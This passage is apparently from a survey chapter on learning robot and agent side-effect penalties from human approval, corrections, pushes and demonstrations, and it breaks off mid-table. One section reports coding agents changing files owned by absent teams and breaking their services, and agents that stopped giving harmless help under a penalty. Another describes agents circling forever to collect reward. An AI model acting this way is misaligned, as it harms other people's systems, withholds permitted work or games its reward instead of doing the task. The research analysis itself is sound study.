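For box-pushing problems with unavoidable damage, the estimate was infinite, so they set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost, because the estimates for avoidable damage were typically no higher than that. Those low estimates also show that clean routes added little to the task cost in these simulated worlds. In the three-route example, the clean route takes 50% more steps than the direct one, and a 15% slack would allow only one and a half extra steps, too few even for the doormat.

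Saisubramanian and colleagues report that their method also reduced unavoidable damage, but they warn that a new plan may achieve little in such cases. For example, if a rug covers the whole floor, every route dirties it.

### Several robots with a shared side effect

Robots that are harmless alone can do damage together. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, give the example of robots pushing boxes in adjacent rooms. Some floors are noisy, and the noise becomes a problem when neighbouring robots cross them at the same time. No single robot's action has a penalty of its own, so the penalty function has to cover joint actions:

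R_N(s, a) = Σ R_l(s_l, a_l)

Here l is a small group of interacting robots, and s_l and a_l are its states and actions. Splitting the penalty by group means a robot has to coordinate only with its neighbours.

People approve or disapprove of joint actions, and the number of possible questions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has 1,000 state-action pairs, two robots have a million joint pairs and four have a trillion. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also test a version in which people judge only the actions in trajectories close to the robots' usual behaviour. A random forest learns from these answers and then replaces the person in a simulator. The researchers assume that the answers contain no errors and that the forest reproduces the person's judgements correctly.

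Each robot learns the values of actions for its own task, discards actions that lose more value than its own slack allows, and coordinates with its neighbours to choose from the rest. In two simulated domains, this reduced side effects more than methods without coordination did.

The robots also use a per-state allowance, calculated from the slack for the whole task. One robot could prevent the noise by waiting a moment, but if the allowance is (1 − γ)δ, the rule would forbid even a one-step wait unless the slack were very large. The robots could still avoid crossing together by choosing between equally short routes.

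### A penalty for language-model agents

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (October 2026) tested a side-effect penalty on agents that edit software. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository, and one needs a change to a file the other owns. A reviewer is supposed to handle such changes but is unavailable. The file's owner can make the change anyway, which the study calls a favour. In the "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, although a safe alternative exists.

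Without the penalty, agents earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed. With it, both agents also lost 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team. The score was then an equally weighted sum, so each failed test for an absent team cancelled one of the agent's own passed tests. The instructions explained the scoring, and the agents saw a running record of their losses.

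The experiment used one model, GPT-6-Luna, with 20 sequences of ten trap tasks for each condition. The penalty reduced both the number of favours and the share that were harmful. Converting the study's percentages into counts makes the trade-off clearer. The last two rows cover agents that lost no points but received reports of the damage from earlier tasks.

| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful | Harmless |
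|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or reports | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Reports of failed tests | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Reports that also identify the change responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and the number of harmless ones rose by 20. Agents often replaced a harmful change with a safe one. In one task, the owner without the penalty widened a code format for every service that used it. With the penalty, the owner added an optional width and left the default alone. But some useful help also disappeared. In another task, the owner without the penalty made a harmless change to how long one service keeps its logs. With the penalty, the owner endorsed the same proposal but never made the edit. The rate of favours and the success rate of the agents asking for help both fell by seven percentage points.

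The scoring may explain part of that fall. The file's owner earned no points for doing a favour and lost points if the favour caused harm, so an owner who cared only about points had no reason to help.

This is weak evidence about penalties learned from people, because automatic tests detected the damage, no person judged it, and the agents did not learn a penalty function from examples. The penalty condition also gave agents information about past damage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing points from the effect of knowing what went wrong. The reports without a penalty reduced harmful favours almost as much as the penalty did, and agents that received them gave more help than agents with neither a penalty nor reports.

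## Approval and disapproval of the agent's actions

A person only has to say yes or no to one action to approve or disapprove of it. The agent can carry out the action and then ask about it, show it in a simulator, or describe it in a question such as "May I push the box over the wool rug?" It records the answer the same way in each case, but if it acts before asking, the owner's "no" can't prevent damage to the rug.

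### Which actions the person judges

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested approval on randomly drawn state-action pairs, like those in their random queries. This kind of query lets a robot learn about a room before entering it. But the researchers warn that people may find it hard to judge actions in isolation, because a single action shows little of the agent's overall behaviour. For example, an owner judging a left turn in the hallway can't tell whether the robot is heading for the rug or the kitchen.

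The owner can instead judge what the robot has just done. This is easier because the owner has seen the whole trip, but the robot learns nothing about places off its route. In the earlier example, the robot learned to avoid wool and then took the route over the doormat. If it asks only after acting, it does 15 units of damage to get two answers. It could have got both without damage by asking about the two actions beforehand. But a robot that chooses its questions at random may ask about a lot of bare floor before it asks about the doormat.

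In the 2022 experiments, the formats that sampled states at random covered more of the state space, and Saisubramanian and colleagues think this contributed to their better results. But wide coverage was not always necessary. The researchers also tested agents that followed the primary policy except for taking a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. These agents probably explored little beyond the primary route, but they often learned enough there to reduce the damage, because many states near that route are critical to the task. They received exact penalties from a simulator, so a person's yes or no might not work as well.

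### Strict and lenient approval

Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated two kinds of approver. A strict approver rejects every action that causes a side effect, and a lenient one rejects only actions with severe side effects. Both reject pushing the box over wool and approve pushing it over bare floor. They disagree about the doormat, which has a true penalty of 5. The agent records a penalty of 10 for the doormat under strict approval and 0 under lenient approval.

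The table shows which of the three routes the robot takes once it has learned these penalties. The slack applies to the whole route, ties go to the shorter route, and the true damage is in brackets.

| Slack in steps | With the true penalties | Strict approval | Lenient approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | direct (10) | direct (10) | direct (10) |
| 2, 3 or 4 | doormat (5) | direct (10) | doormat (5) |
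| 5 or more | clean (0) | clean (0) | doormat (5) |

With a slack of 2, the clean route is too long, so a robot trained by a strict approver ruins the rug, as it did when that route was blocked. A robot trained by a lenient approver has time to avoid all damage with a slack of 5, but it predicts no damage on the doormat, so it does not walk the three extra steps.

In the simulations, strict approval substantially reduced avoidable damage after 500 answers. Lenient approval did worse because it gave the agent no information about mild damage.

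Strict approval can also fail without a tie, because the robot only minimises the number of harmful actions. It would choose two pushes across wool, which it records as a penalty of 20, rather than three pushes across a doormat, which it records as 30. The true penalties are 20 for the wool and 15 for the doormat.

Suppose the robot asks the owner both whether an action does any damage and whether the damage is severe, scores each answer 0 for no or 10 for yes, and averages the scores. Wool then gets 10, the doormat 5 and bare floor 0, which are the true values. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that their framework allows finer forms of approval like this. Asking for a severity label would collect the same information in one answer.

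### What a "yes" means

Both approvers in the simulations judge an action by whether it caused a side effect and how bad the side effect was. A real owner who approves an action may be judging it on something else.

TAMER trains an agent from human approval alone, with no task reward, and assumes that the person is judging the action as a whole. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), people watched an agent and pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's signal for action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest prediction. After each signal h, it adjusts the function to reduce the error, h − Ĥ(s, a). It changes nothing when the person is silent, because they may have stopped paying attention.

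Nine people used approval and disapproval to train agents to play Tetris, and nineteen used them to train a simulated car to climb out of a valley, a standard test called Mountain Car. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the published methods that Knox and Stone compared them with cleared five at most. Some of those methods eventually did far better, and one cleared more than 580,000 lines after 3,000 games.

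Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before pressing a key, so TAMER does not add up future approval. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore classifies TAMER as a method that treats approval as a sample of the optimal action-value function, the same kind of Q(s, a) that the task-first planner uses.

Such answers would distort a side-effect penalty in two ways. First, they also reflect progress on the task. An owner in a hurry might reject the first step of the clean route because it is slow, and the robot would record a penalty of 10 for a step that damages nothing. Second, they reflect damage done by later steps. An owner who foresees the damage might reject the turn towards the rug as well as the push over it. The robot would then record 20 for a route whose true penalty is 10, and a planner that weighs steps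 and damage equally would accept up to twenty extra steps to avoid it. A narrower question, such as "Does this step itself damage anything?", might prevent both errors.

### Approval that depends on what the agent used to do

COACH, a later method, interprets approval relative to the agent's current behaviour. The survey describes COACH as treating each signal as a sample of the *advantage* function:

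A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of following the current policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and then following that policy. An action has a positive advantage if it is better than what the agent would normally do. The same action can therefore deserve approval when the agent is a beginner and disapproval once it is an expert.

For a penalty, this is dangerous. Ignore the task for a moment, and suppose the owner compares the damage from the robot's new action with the damage from its usual one:

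| Usual route | New route | Reduction in damage | Likely answer | Recorded for the doormat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over the rug | over the doormat | 10 − 5 = 5 | yes | 0 |
| clean | over the doormat | 0 − 5 = −5 | no | 10 |

The doormat's true penalty is 5 in both rows. In the first row, the owner praises the robot to encourage it because it has stopped ruining the rug, and the robot concludes that doormats are safe. It then predicts a penalty of 0 on a shorter route than the clean one, so even with a slack of 5 it has no reason to try the clean route. Praising a robot for a partial improvement can therefore keep it from improving further.

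If the agent knows that the owner is comparing actions, it can infer less from each answer. It would take a yes in the first row to mean only that the doormat is less bad than the rug, which is true, and would not conclude that the doormat is harmless. Asking about random pairs may also make the owner compare less, because there is no recent behaviour to compare the action with, though they might still compare it with the previous question.

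Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so that the same behaviour earns less approval later. They did not test this, but they chose a learning method that could follow such a change. A random forest fitted to all the answers at once could not, because it gives approvals from the robot's first week the same weight as recent ones.

### Approval as a message

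A person may also use approval to guide the agent. An owner who says yes each time the robot turns towards the front door may mean "keep going this way", not that each turn is valuable in itself. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms would not make this distinction, because they treat every positive signal as reward to collect. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) questioned the assumption that people's rewards are compatible with these algorithms, and studied how untrained people taught a simulated robot.

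Later experiments showed that this assumption can fail badly. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) used models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' signals as rewards for new agents. Performance fell as the discount factor γ rose. At γ = 1, where future reward counts in full, all 19 models led to the worst possible score. Knox and Stone watched the agents trained on five of these models, and all five kept moving in loops.

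The *positive circuits problem* arises when the signals around a loop add up to more than zero. The agent can then collect reward forever by repeating the loop, whereas reaching the goal would stop the reward. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 does not solve the problem. With γ = 0.99, a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than the return from any route to the goal.

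Those trainers had worked with agents that valued only immediate approval, so they might have adapted their signals to that. In a second experiment, 42 people used reward and punishment to train a robot online to find water as fast as possible in a grid of 30 cells. During training, the robot used one of five values of γ. Agents with a higher γ again did worse. In 35 of the 42 cases, the person's signals added up to a positive total around at least one loop. A robot trying to maximize that total could keep circling and never reach the water, so the signals make more sense as comments on individual moves.

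A side-effect penalty avoids this trap because the robot records a yes as 0 rather than as a positive number. No loop can total more than 0, however much the owner praises the robot. The robot could still circle to avoid a penalty, so the planner needs a limit on lost task performance. Excessive praise is also still harmful because each undeserved yes hides damage.

### Delayed answers

When a person comments while the agent keeps moving, the agent has to work out which action the comment refers to, a problem known as credit assignment. Stopping to ask about one action avoids this problem. From experience and studies of human response times, Knox and Stone concluded that a person can label individual actions when they are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. The Tetris agents made less than one move per second, so trainers could respond to each move, but the car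 acted about every 0.15 seconds.

For the car, TAMER spread each signal over recent actions. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was responding to something that had happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. An action's share of the credit is the fraction of the window that it occupied. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, the shares are:

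| Time before the signal | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 37.5% |

Suppose a robot moving at this speed drives over the edge of the rug for a single step, 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before the owner shouts "no". The rule assigns 62.5% of the blame to two harmless steps on bare floor. Over many signals, the errors may average out, since the owner will usually complain when the robot touches the rug but not when it stays on the floor. With only a few signals, the robot could learn to avoid the floor next to the rug.

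Feedback can also be delayed because the owner doesn't notice a side effect right away. They may discover a stain only after the robot has moved the box away, or when they get home that evening. TAMER's window covers less than a second, and Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for later work. Side effects are often hidden or delayed in this way, because people tend to watch the robot's progress on the task rather than its effect on the floor.

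### The bias towards praise

People who train agents with approval usually give more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone report that, in an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 69.8% of all rewards were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when the agents were generally at their worst, 16 of the 18 participants gave more positive rewards than negative ones. Knox and Stone found the same tendency in their own data from 27 people who taught agents Tetris and 19 who taught them Mountain Car. The total of the positive signals exceeded that of the negative ones for 45 of these 46 trainers and equaled it for the other.

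Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) write in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* that 17% of participants kept giving a Tetris agent positive feedback despite its terrible performance. They cite Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, a shorter paper that preceded the 2014 article, but the figure does not appear there. Knox and Stone instead report, in a note at the end, that all eight trainers whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game still gave more praise than criticism. Many of these agents averaged less than one line.

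The 17% probably comes from dividing those eight trainers by all 46, but only 27 of the 46 taught Tetris, and eight out of 27 is 30%. These trainers came from the control group of an experiment in *How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, not from the first TAMER study, which had nine Tetris trainers.

The 30% figure is the share of Tetris trainers whose agents failed, not the share of people who praise a failing agent. The one trainer who did not favour praise was teaching Mountain Car, so every trainer with a failing Tetris agent gave it more praise than criticism. Eight people is a small group, though, and a positive total does not mean that they approved of every bad move. The praise may also have helped cause the failures.

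The bias toward praise varies. In the online experiment with 42 trainers, only two thirds gave more praise than criticism, and the ratio of praise to criticism fell as γ rose. Knox and Stone suggest that trainers adjusted to agents that responded badly to praise. One trainer said that the robot hardly reacted to the reward key and only the punishment key worked.

All of these people were judging how well an agent did its task. An owner judging a ruined rug might be less generous, or might be more generous if pleased that the robot delivered the box on time. If the bias carries over, its effect depends on how the agent combines the answers. Suppose an owner who means to be strict lets 3 of 10 pushes over wool pass, and 6 of 10 over the doormat. A forest that averages numbers predicts penalties of about 7 and 4. Both are too low but in the right order, so a robot with a slack of 2 now spares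 the rug, which it would have ruined if the owner had been perfectly consistent. A classifier that takes the most common label predicts severe damage on wool and none on the doormat, as if the owner were lenient.

Eggers and colleagues tested whether people praise a robot more when it looks cute. Fourteen participants watched recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a plush toy and put it in a target area, and pressed keys to give positive or negative feedback. Each participant judged the robot with two faces, one of which had larger eyes set lower, and saw two successful attempts and two failures with each face.

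The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 for the cute face and 1.71 for the plain one. With such a small sample, the difference could be chance (p = 0.061 in a one-sided test). The paper's discussion includes this caveat, but its conclusion reports a statistical effect. The gripper also broke partway through the study. The stronger result is that praise outweighed criticism on average for both faces, even though half of the recordings showed failures. These results suggest that designers of household robots should check whether a friendly appearance causes the penalty function to miss damage, but they do not establish that it will.

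Eggers and colleagues also tried to correct for the bias. Their version of TAMER scores how appropriate a person's feedback is and, when the score falls too low, randomly turns some of the praise into criticism. In three short trials on a simulated grid, it did better than ordinary TAMER when there was too much praise and equally well when the feedback was ideal. But it calculates the score by comparing the feedback with a reward function that already rates each action correctly. An agent learning a side-effect penalty has no such function, because it is still trying to learn the correct ratings from the person's feedback.

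## Corrections while the agent acts

An owner who rejects an action leaves the robot to find a better one by itself, whereas an owner who corrects it supplies the better action. Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated corrections as follows:

1. The robot follows its primary policy while a person watches.
2. If the person sees an unacceptable action, they stop the robot and name an acceptable action for that state. If every action there does damage, they name the least harmful one.
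3. The robot records a penalty of 0 for the named action and k for every other action in that state.
4. If the person doesn't interrupt, the robot records a penalty of 0 for the action it took.
5. The robot continues until it reaches the goal or the person interrupts again.

The robot replans only after it has collected the feedback. If the shortest way to the goal still crosses the rug, the robot may turn back towards the rug after every correction, and the owner may have to redirect it at each step along the edge.

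### Four labels from one interruption

Suppose the robot is at the edge of a wool rug with its box. Pushing forward or left would take the box onto the wool, and pushing right or back would keep it on bare floor. The robot pushes forward, and the owner either says "go right" or says nothing.

| Action | True penalty | Recorded after "go right" | Recorded after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10 | 10 | 0 |
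| Left | 10 | 10 | no label |
| Right | 0 | 0 | no label |
| Back | 0 | 10 | no label |

The correction produces four labels. Three are right, but the label on pushing back is wrong because that action damages nothing. In a state with m harmless actions, a correction mislabels m − 1 of them because the owner can name only one.

Further corrections only partly fix this. If the owner says "right" and "back" equally often in states that look the same to the robot, a forest that averages the numeric labels predicts a penalty of about 5 for each, too high but still below the 10 for the wool. With three harmless actions named equally often, each gets a 0 only a third of the time, and a classifier that takes the most common label predicts severe damage from all three. An owner who always says "right" out of habit never corrects the label on "back".

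The false labels often do little harm, because the robot can still take the action that the owner named. They matter when that action starts a long detour. Suppose going right adds six steps, going back adds two, and the slack is five. The robot can't go right within the slack, and it predicts the same damage from going back as from crossing the rug. It breaks the tie in favour of the task, so it crosses the rug and ruins it.

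When every action does damage, the error is in the penalty for the named action instead. If something blocks the clean route in the three-route example, the owner sends the robot over the doormat, and the robot records 0 for the doormat and 10 for the wool rug. Both the 0 and the doormat's true penalty of 5 are below 10, so a robot with a slack of two now avoids the rug, which strict approval could not achieve. But the robot has learned that the doormat is harmless, as it would from lenient approval, so it will keep using the doormat when the clean route opens again.

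A late interruption is worse than an imprecise one. Suppose the robot crosses a corner of the rug in one step, and the owner reacts one step later, when the robot is on bare floor and all four actions are harmless. The robot records 0 for the step that did the damage and 10 for three harmless actions, so four of its five labels are false. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* uses the same labelling rule and excludes this case by assuming that feedback is immediate and accurate. (It also has a version in which the person states the severity of the action they interrupted.)

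### Silence read as consent

The fourth step of the procedure works only if the person watches all the time, which Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge may be infeasible in many settings. In the 2026 version, the person supervises the robot only in states selected for a query.

Suppose the owner leaves the room while the robot pushes the box onto six cells of wool. The robot records six penalties of 0. On the next trip the owner is watching and stops the robot at the first cell, which adds one penalty of 10. If all seven pushes look the same to the robot, the average penalty is about 1.4. A robot that puts the task first would still avoid the wool if it had a clean route within its slack, since any positive penalty is worse than none. A classifier that takes the most common label would predict no damage until the owner had made seven corrections, enough to outnumber the six zeros from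 the unsupervised trip.

The agent could instead learn nothing from silence, as in TAMER and in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021). The robot then learns nothing false from an unsupervised trip, but it also gets no labels for the many acceptable steps that an attentive owner watches without objecting.

Ignoring silence doesn't help when the person is watching but tolerates some of the damage. Schmittle and colleagues tested this with a small simulated car that had to follow a path through a house. The teacher was a computer program designed to keep the car away from stairs and chairs, and it corrected the car only when an action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0, the program corrected every departure from its own choice, and the car learned to behave much as intended. As they raised the threshold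 to 1, the corrections became rarer and the car stopped avoiding the stairs and chairs. They recommend a threshold between 0.25 and 0.5 as a compromise between good behaviour and the teacher's effort. An owner at home can't set a threshold like this, and may let small stains pass for the first week without expecting the robot to keep making them.

### Correcting a robot by pushing it

A person can correct a robot arm by pushing it. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

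Their robot scores a path ξ by adding up weighted features:

R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here Φ₁(ξ) is the total of the first feature along the path, such as the distance from a vase, and θ₁ is its weight. The person knows the right weights and the robot doesn't. The robot responds to a push in four steps:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push. The bend spreads smoothly to the points before and after the contact, while the start and the goal stay fixed.
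2. It treats the bent path as the one the person wanted, and calculates the feature totals of both paths.
3. It changes the weights: new θ = old θ + α × [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)].
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the task.

The number α sets the size of the step. The rule comes from a model of the person, who is more likely to make a correction if it improves the path a lot and takes little effort. After one push, the best estimate of the weights is the θ that maximises

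θ · [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)] − ‖θ − old θ‖² / 2α

The first term favours weights that make the bent path score much better than the planned one, and the second keeps the weights near their old values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update in step 3.

For example, suppose the robot cares only about path length, with a weight of −1 on length and 0 on distance from the vase. Its planned path has a length of 1.0 and a total distance of 4.0 from the vase. A push bends the path away from the vase, which raises the length to 1.2 and the distance to 5.0. With α = 0.5, the new weights are:

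- distance: 0 + 0.5 × (5.0 − 4.0) = 0.5
- length: −1 + 0.5 × (1.2 − 1.0) = −0.9

The planned path scored −1.0 and the bent path −1.2 under the old weights. They score 1.1 and 1.42 under the new weights, so the robot now prefers the bent path. It will also keep its distance from a second vase further along, because it has learned a weight and not just a new path.

The change in the length weight is a mistake, however. The person accepted a longer path to keep the vase safe, but the robot now treats length as less important. Length is part of the task, and feedback about damage should not change its weight. The designer can prevent this by fixing the task weights and letting pushes change only the others. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) held the weight on path length fixed in their simulations in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, although they did so to study the other features,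 not to protect the task.

Even then, the result is a weighted sum of task and damage, and the weight depends on how people push. A harder push bends the path further and produces a bigger update, so someone who shoves the arm away from a cheap vase can teach a larger penalty than someone who gently guides it away from an expensive one.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and an arm that carried a cup. The arm began with the wrong objective, and participants had to make it keep the cup upright, carry it lower over the table, or keep it away from a laptop. Participants used less force on the learning arm, and spent less time touching it, than with an arm that only gave way when pushed and then returned to its path. The learning arm's paths were also closer to the desired ones. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well it understood them at 5.1 on average, against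 1.7 for the other arm. They did not find the learning arm more predictable, and one remarked that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

The results show that people can communicate an objective to the robot by pushing its arm. It is less clear whether the robot can learn an owner's own preferences, because the researchers chose the objective and showed participants the desired path beforehand. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the arm had only one weight to learn in each task.

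### Changes the person did not intend

With more features, a push can teach several wrong lessons at once. An arm with seven joints is awkward to move by hand, and a person who pushes it away from a vase may also tilt the cup it is holding. Suppose the robot has a third feature, how upright the cup is, and the same push lowers its total from 5.0 to 4.4:

| | Distance from vase | Path length | Cup upright |
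|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Change in feature total | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| New weights, all features updated | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| New weights, one feature updated | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

If the robot updates all its reward weights, it penalizes spilling coffee less after a correction that had nothing to do with coffee. The person then has to notice this and push the robot again to undo it.

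*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018) proposes the remedy shown in the last row. The robot assumes that the person means to change one feature with each push, guesses which one, and updates only that feature's weight. Ideally, it would calculate how changing each weight would change the best path, and pick the weight that best explains the push. That calculation is too slow to run during a push, so the robot picks the feature whose total changed most. A later push can change a different weight.

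This shortcut depends on the scale of the features, so the designer has to normalise them. It also fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had lowered the cup's total by 1.2 instead of 0.6, the robot would have learned only that spilling matters less, and nothing about the vase.

Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in simulation and with people. The rules behaved identically when a simulated person corrected the robot perfectly. When the simulated person's pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards their own body, the robot that updated every feature needed corrections on an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one feature.

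Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm in two tasks. When the cup's angle and its height above the table were both wrong, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, this method made the robot better at leaving the cup's angle alone, but the robot learned the height less accurately. This may be because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the height weight didn't change.

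On both tasks, the one-feature rule moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants agreed that they had less to undo. But it did not reduce the force or time they spent on corrections, and the paths the arm followed were no better overall. The benefit was mainly in what the robot had learned by the end, which is still valuable for a side-effect penalty because the robot will use the penalty on later trips.

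Both rules treat each push as independent evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that an intricate task often takes several connected corrections. For example, a person may lift the arm and then push it sideways to get it past a vase. Taken alone, the lift seems to show that the person prefers things to be carried high.

### Saying what was wrong

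Speech lets a person name the feature they care about. An owner who says "no, not over the wool" tells the robot why it was wrong to push forward, and gives it no reason to penalize pushing back. If the owner only says "no", the robot can't tell whether they object to the wool, the speed or the direction.

Appelgren and Lascarides (2023) measured how much the extra words help in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*. Their motivating example is a robot that should wipe almonds off a table gently and marker pen firmly. In the experiment, coloured shapes stood in for the things to be wiped, and the agent chose the speed, energy and direction of an abstract movement. The agent had to learn the meanings of the colour words and adverbs from the corrections.

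A correction can be full, stating the whole rule ("no, when you see red squares do it gently"), or partial, giving only the manner ("no, gently"). If the object is a red square, the rule behind a partial correction could concern red things, squares, or only red squares. For each possible rule, the agent keeps a positive count a, which increases when a correction fits the rule, and a negative count b, which increases when an approved action breaks it. The agent's belief in the rule is a / (a + b).

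Each trial had 100 situations. Appelgren and Lascarides report the mean terminal regret, which is the average number of situations in which the agent got the manner wrong:

| Agent | Half of the rules stated only in part | All rules stated in full |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 31 | 16 |
| Learns only from "yes" and plain "no" | 16 | 10 |
| Uses the wording but ignores "yes" | 13 | 7 |
| Uses the wording and "yes" | 11 | 5 |

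The agent that used the wording made about a third fewer mistakes than the plain-"no" agent in the first experiment and half as many in the second. The study used a simulated teacher that always told the truth and never missed a mistake, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a distracted owner.

Some of the difference may also come from how the agents learned, rather than from the wording. The plain-"no" agent stored each situation as a separate case and did not learn that "red" covers a range of shades, so a better learner might have learned more from the same yes-or-no answers.

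When the agent ignored "yes", it made two extra mistakes in each experiment (third row), so confirming that an action was right is useful even when the corrections are detailed. A spoken "yes" also shows that the person was paying attention. A robot that asked for an occasional "yes" could therefore get some of the benefit of reading silence as consent without mistaking a person's absence for approval.

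### Comparing kinds of correction

Schmittle and colleagues compared three ways to correct their simulated car, which repeatedly chose among 64 one-metre paths. The teacher could name the best path, say which of two paths was better, or give a general instruction such as "avoid doors". They ran ten trials of each method in each of three simulated houses, with a different programmed teacher in each house.

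The car always needed the fewest corrections when the teacher named the best path. Which of the other two methods did better depended on the house and the teacher. When the teacher named a path, the car assigned a loss of 0 to that path and 100 to the other 63, much like the rule that marks every action except the correction as unacceptable. Many of those 63 paths must have been nearly as good as the best one. The car still learned, probably because it received a great many corrections and each one changed its weights only slightly.

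Schmittle and colleagues also prove that the agent can learn from corrections that fall short of the best action. They measure a correction's quality by α (unrelated to the step size above), the share of the possible improvement that the correction achieves. If the agent's action has a loss of 10, the best action has a loss of 0 and the suggested one has a loss of 4, then α is 0.6. Over T rounds, the agent's total excess loss grows no faster than √T / α, so the average per round shrinks towards zero, though more slowly when the corrections are poor.

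The proof assumes that some policy the agent can represent fits nearly all of the feedback. That assumption fails if an owner says "right" on Monday and "back" on Tuesday in states that look the same to the robot, even though both answers are good.

Programmed teachers also make the most informative format, picking the best of 64 paths, look easier to use than it is. A program can pick instantly, but a person watching a moving car would find it much easier to say "avoid doors". Schmittle and colleagues left tests with human teachers for future work.

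## Demonstrations of a safe way to do the task

In a demonstration, the owner does the whole task from start to goal, instead of watching the robot work and correcting it. The robot works out afterwards what to learn. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider demonstrating easier for people than supervising or correcting an agent. The robot uses the demonstration only as evidence about damage, and still plans its own route rather than copying the owner's.

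### Marking every difference as harm

The simplest way to get labels from a demonstration is *demo-action mismatch*. For each state in the demonstration, the robot compares the owner's action with the one its primary policy would take there. If they match, it records a penalty of 0. If they differ, it assumes its own action does damage and records a penalty of 10.

Suppose the owner pushes the box along the clean route. At the junction where the routes split, the primary policy would go straight on, so the robot records a penalty of 10 for that move. This label is correct if the wool rug begins right there. But if the rug begins three steps later, the robot has penalized a harmless push over bare floor and still has no label for wool.

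The rule also penalizes actions that the owner avoids only out of habit. Suppose the robot has to move a box five cells forward and five cells to the right across an empty room. There are 252 equally short routes, and the primary policy picks one, say forward first. An owner who goes right first disagrees with that policy in five states, so the robot records five penalties of 10 for harmless actions. If the owner always takes that route, more demonstrations only repeat the error.

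The robot also gets no labels for states that the owner avoids. A careful owner never pushes the box over wool, so no demonstration includes a state with the box on wool. In the 2022 experiments, the damage did not always fall as the number of demonstrations grew. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of examples of harmful actions. They also point out that the demonstrated actions may exceed the robot's slack. A robot with a slack of two steps can't take the owner's 15-step route, and it learns nothing from the demonstration about the doormat route, which it could take.

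### Reasoning from the routes people pass over

The robot can learn more from a demonstration if it uses what it knows about the task. It knows that the owner took 15 steps but could have finished in 10. If the owner wanted to finish quickly, something about the shorter routes must have put them off.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) derives unsafe examples from safe demonstrations. The method samples trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstrated one and treats them as unsafe because the demonstrator did not choose them. Nobody has to damage a rug to produce these examples. The method also avoids the false alarms in the empty room, because none of the 252 paths is shorter than the owner's.

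An unsafe trajectory contains at least one forbidden step, but the robot still has to work out which one. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the possible explanations by how probable they make the demonstrations. The robot already has the task reward, and looks for *constraints*, which are states, actions or features that the demonstrator must avoid:

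1. Assume that people take better routes more often. The probability of a route ξ is e^(βR(ξ)) / Z, where R(ξ) is its task reward, β is the rationality coefficient, and Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all possible routes.
2. List the candidate constraints, such as "never push the box over wool", and discard any that a demonstration breaks.
3. Choose the candidate that rules out the largest share of the routes people would otherwise be expected to take.
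4. Add it to the list, recalculate the probabilities, and repeat until another constraint barely improves the fit.

The third step works because ruling out a route removes its term from Z. The demonstrated route's reward doesn't change, so a smaller Z makes that route more probable.

For the three routes, let R be minus the number of steps and let β be 0.5. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the demonstrations. Because the owner always takes the clean route, the divergence equals minus the natural logarithm of that route's predicted probability.

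| Constraints so far | Direct | Doormat | Clean | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
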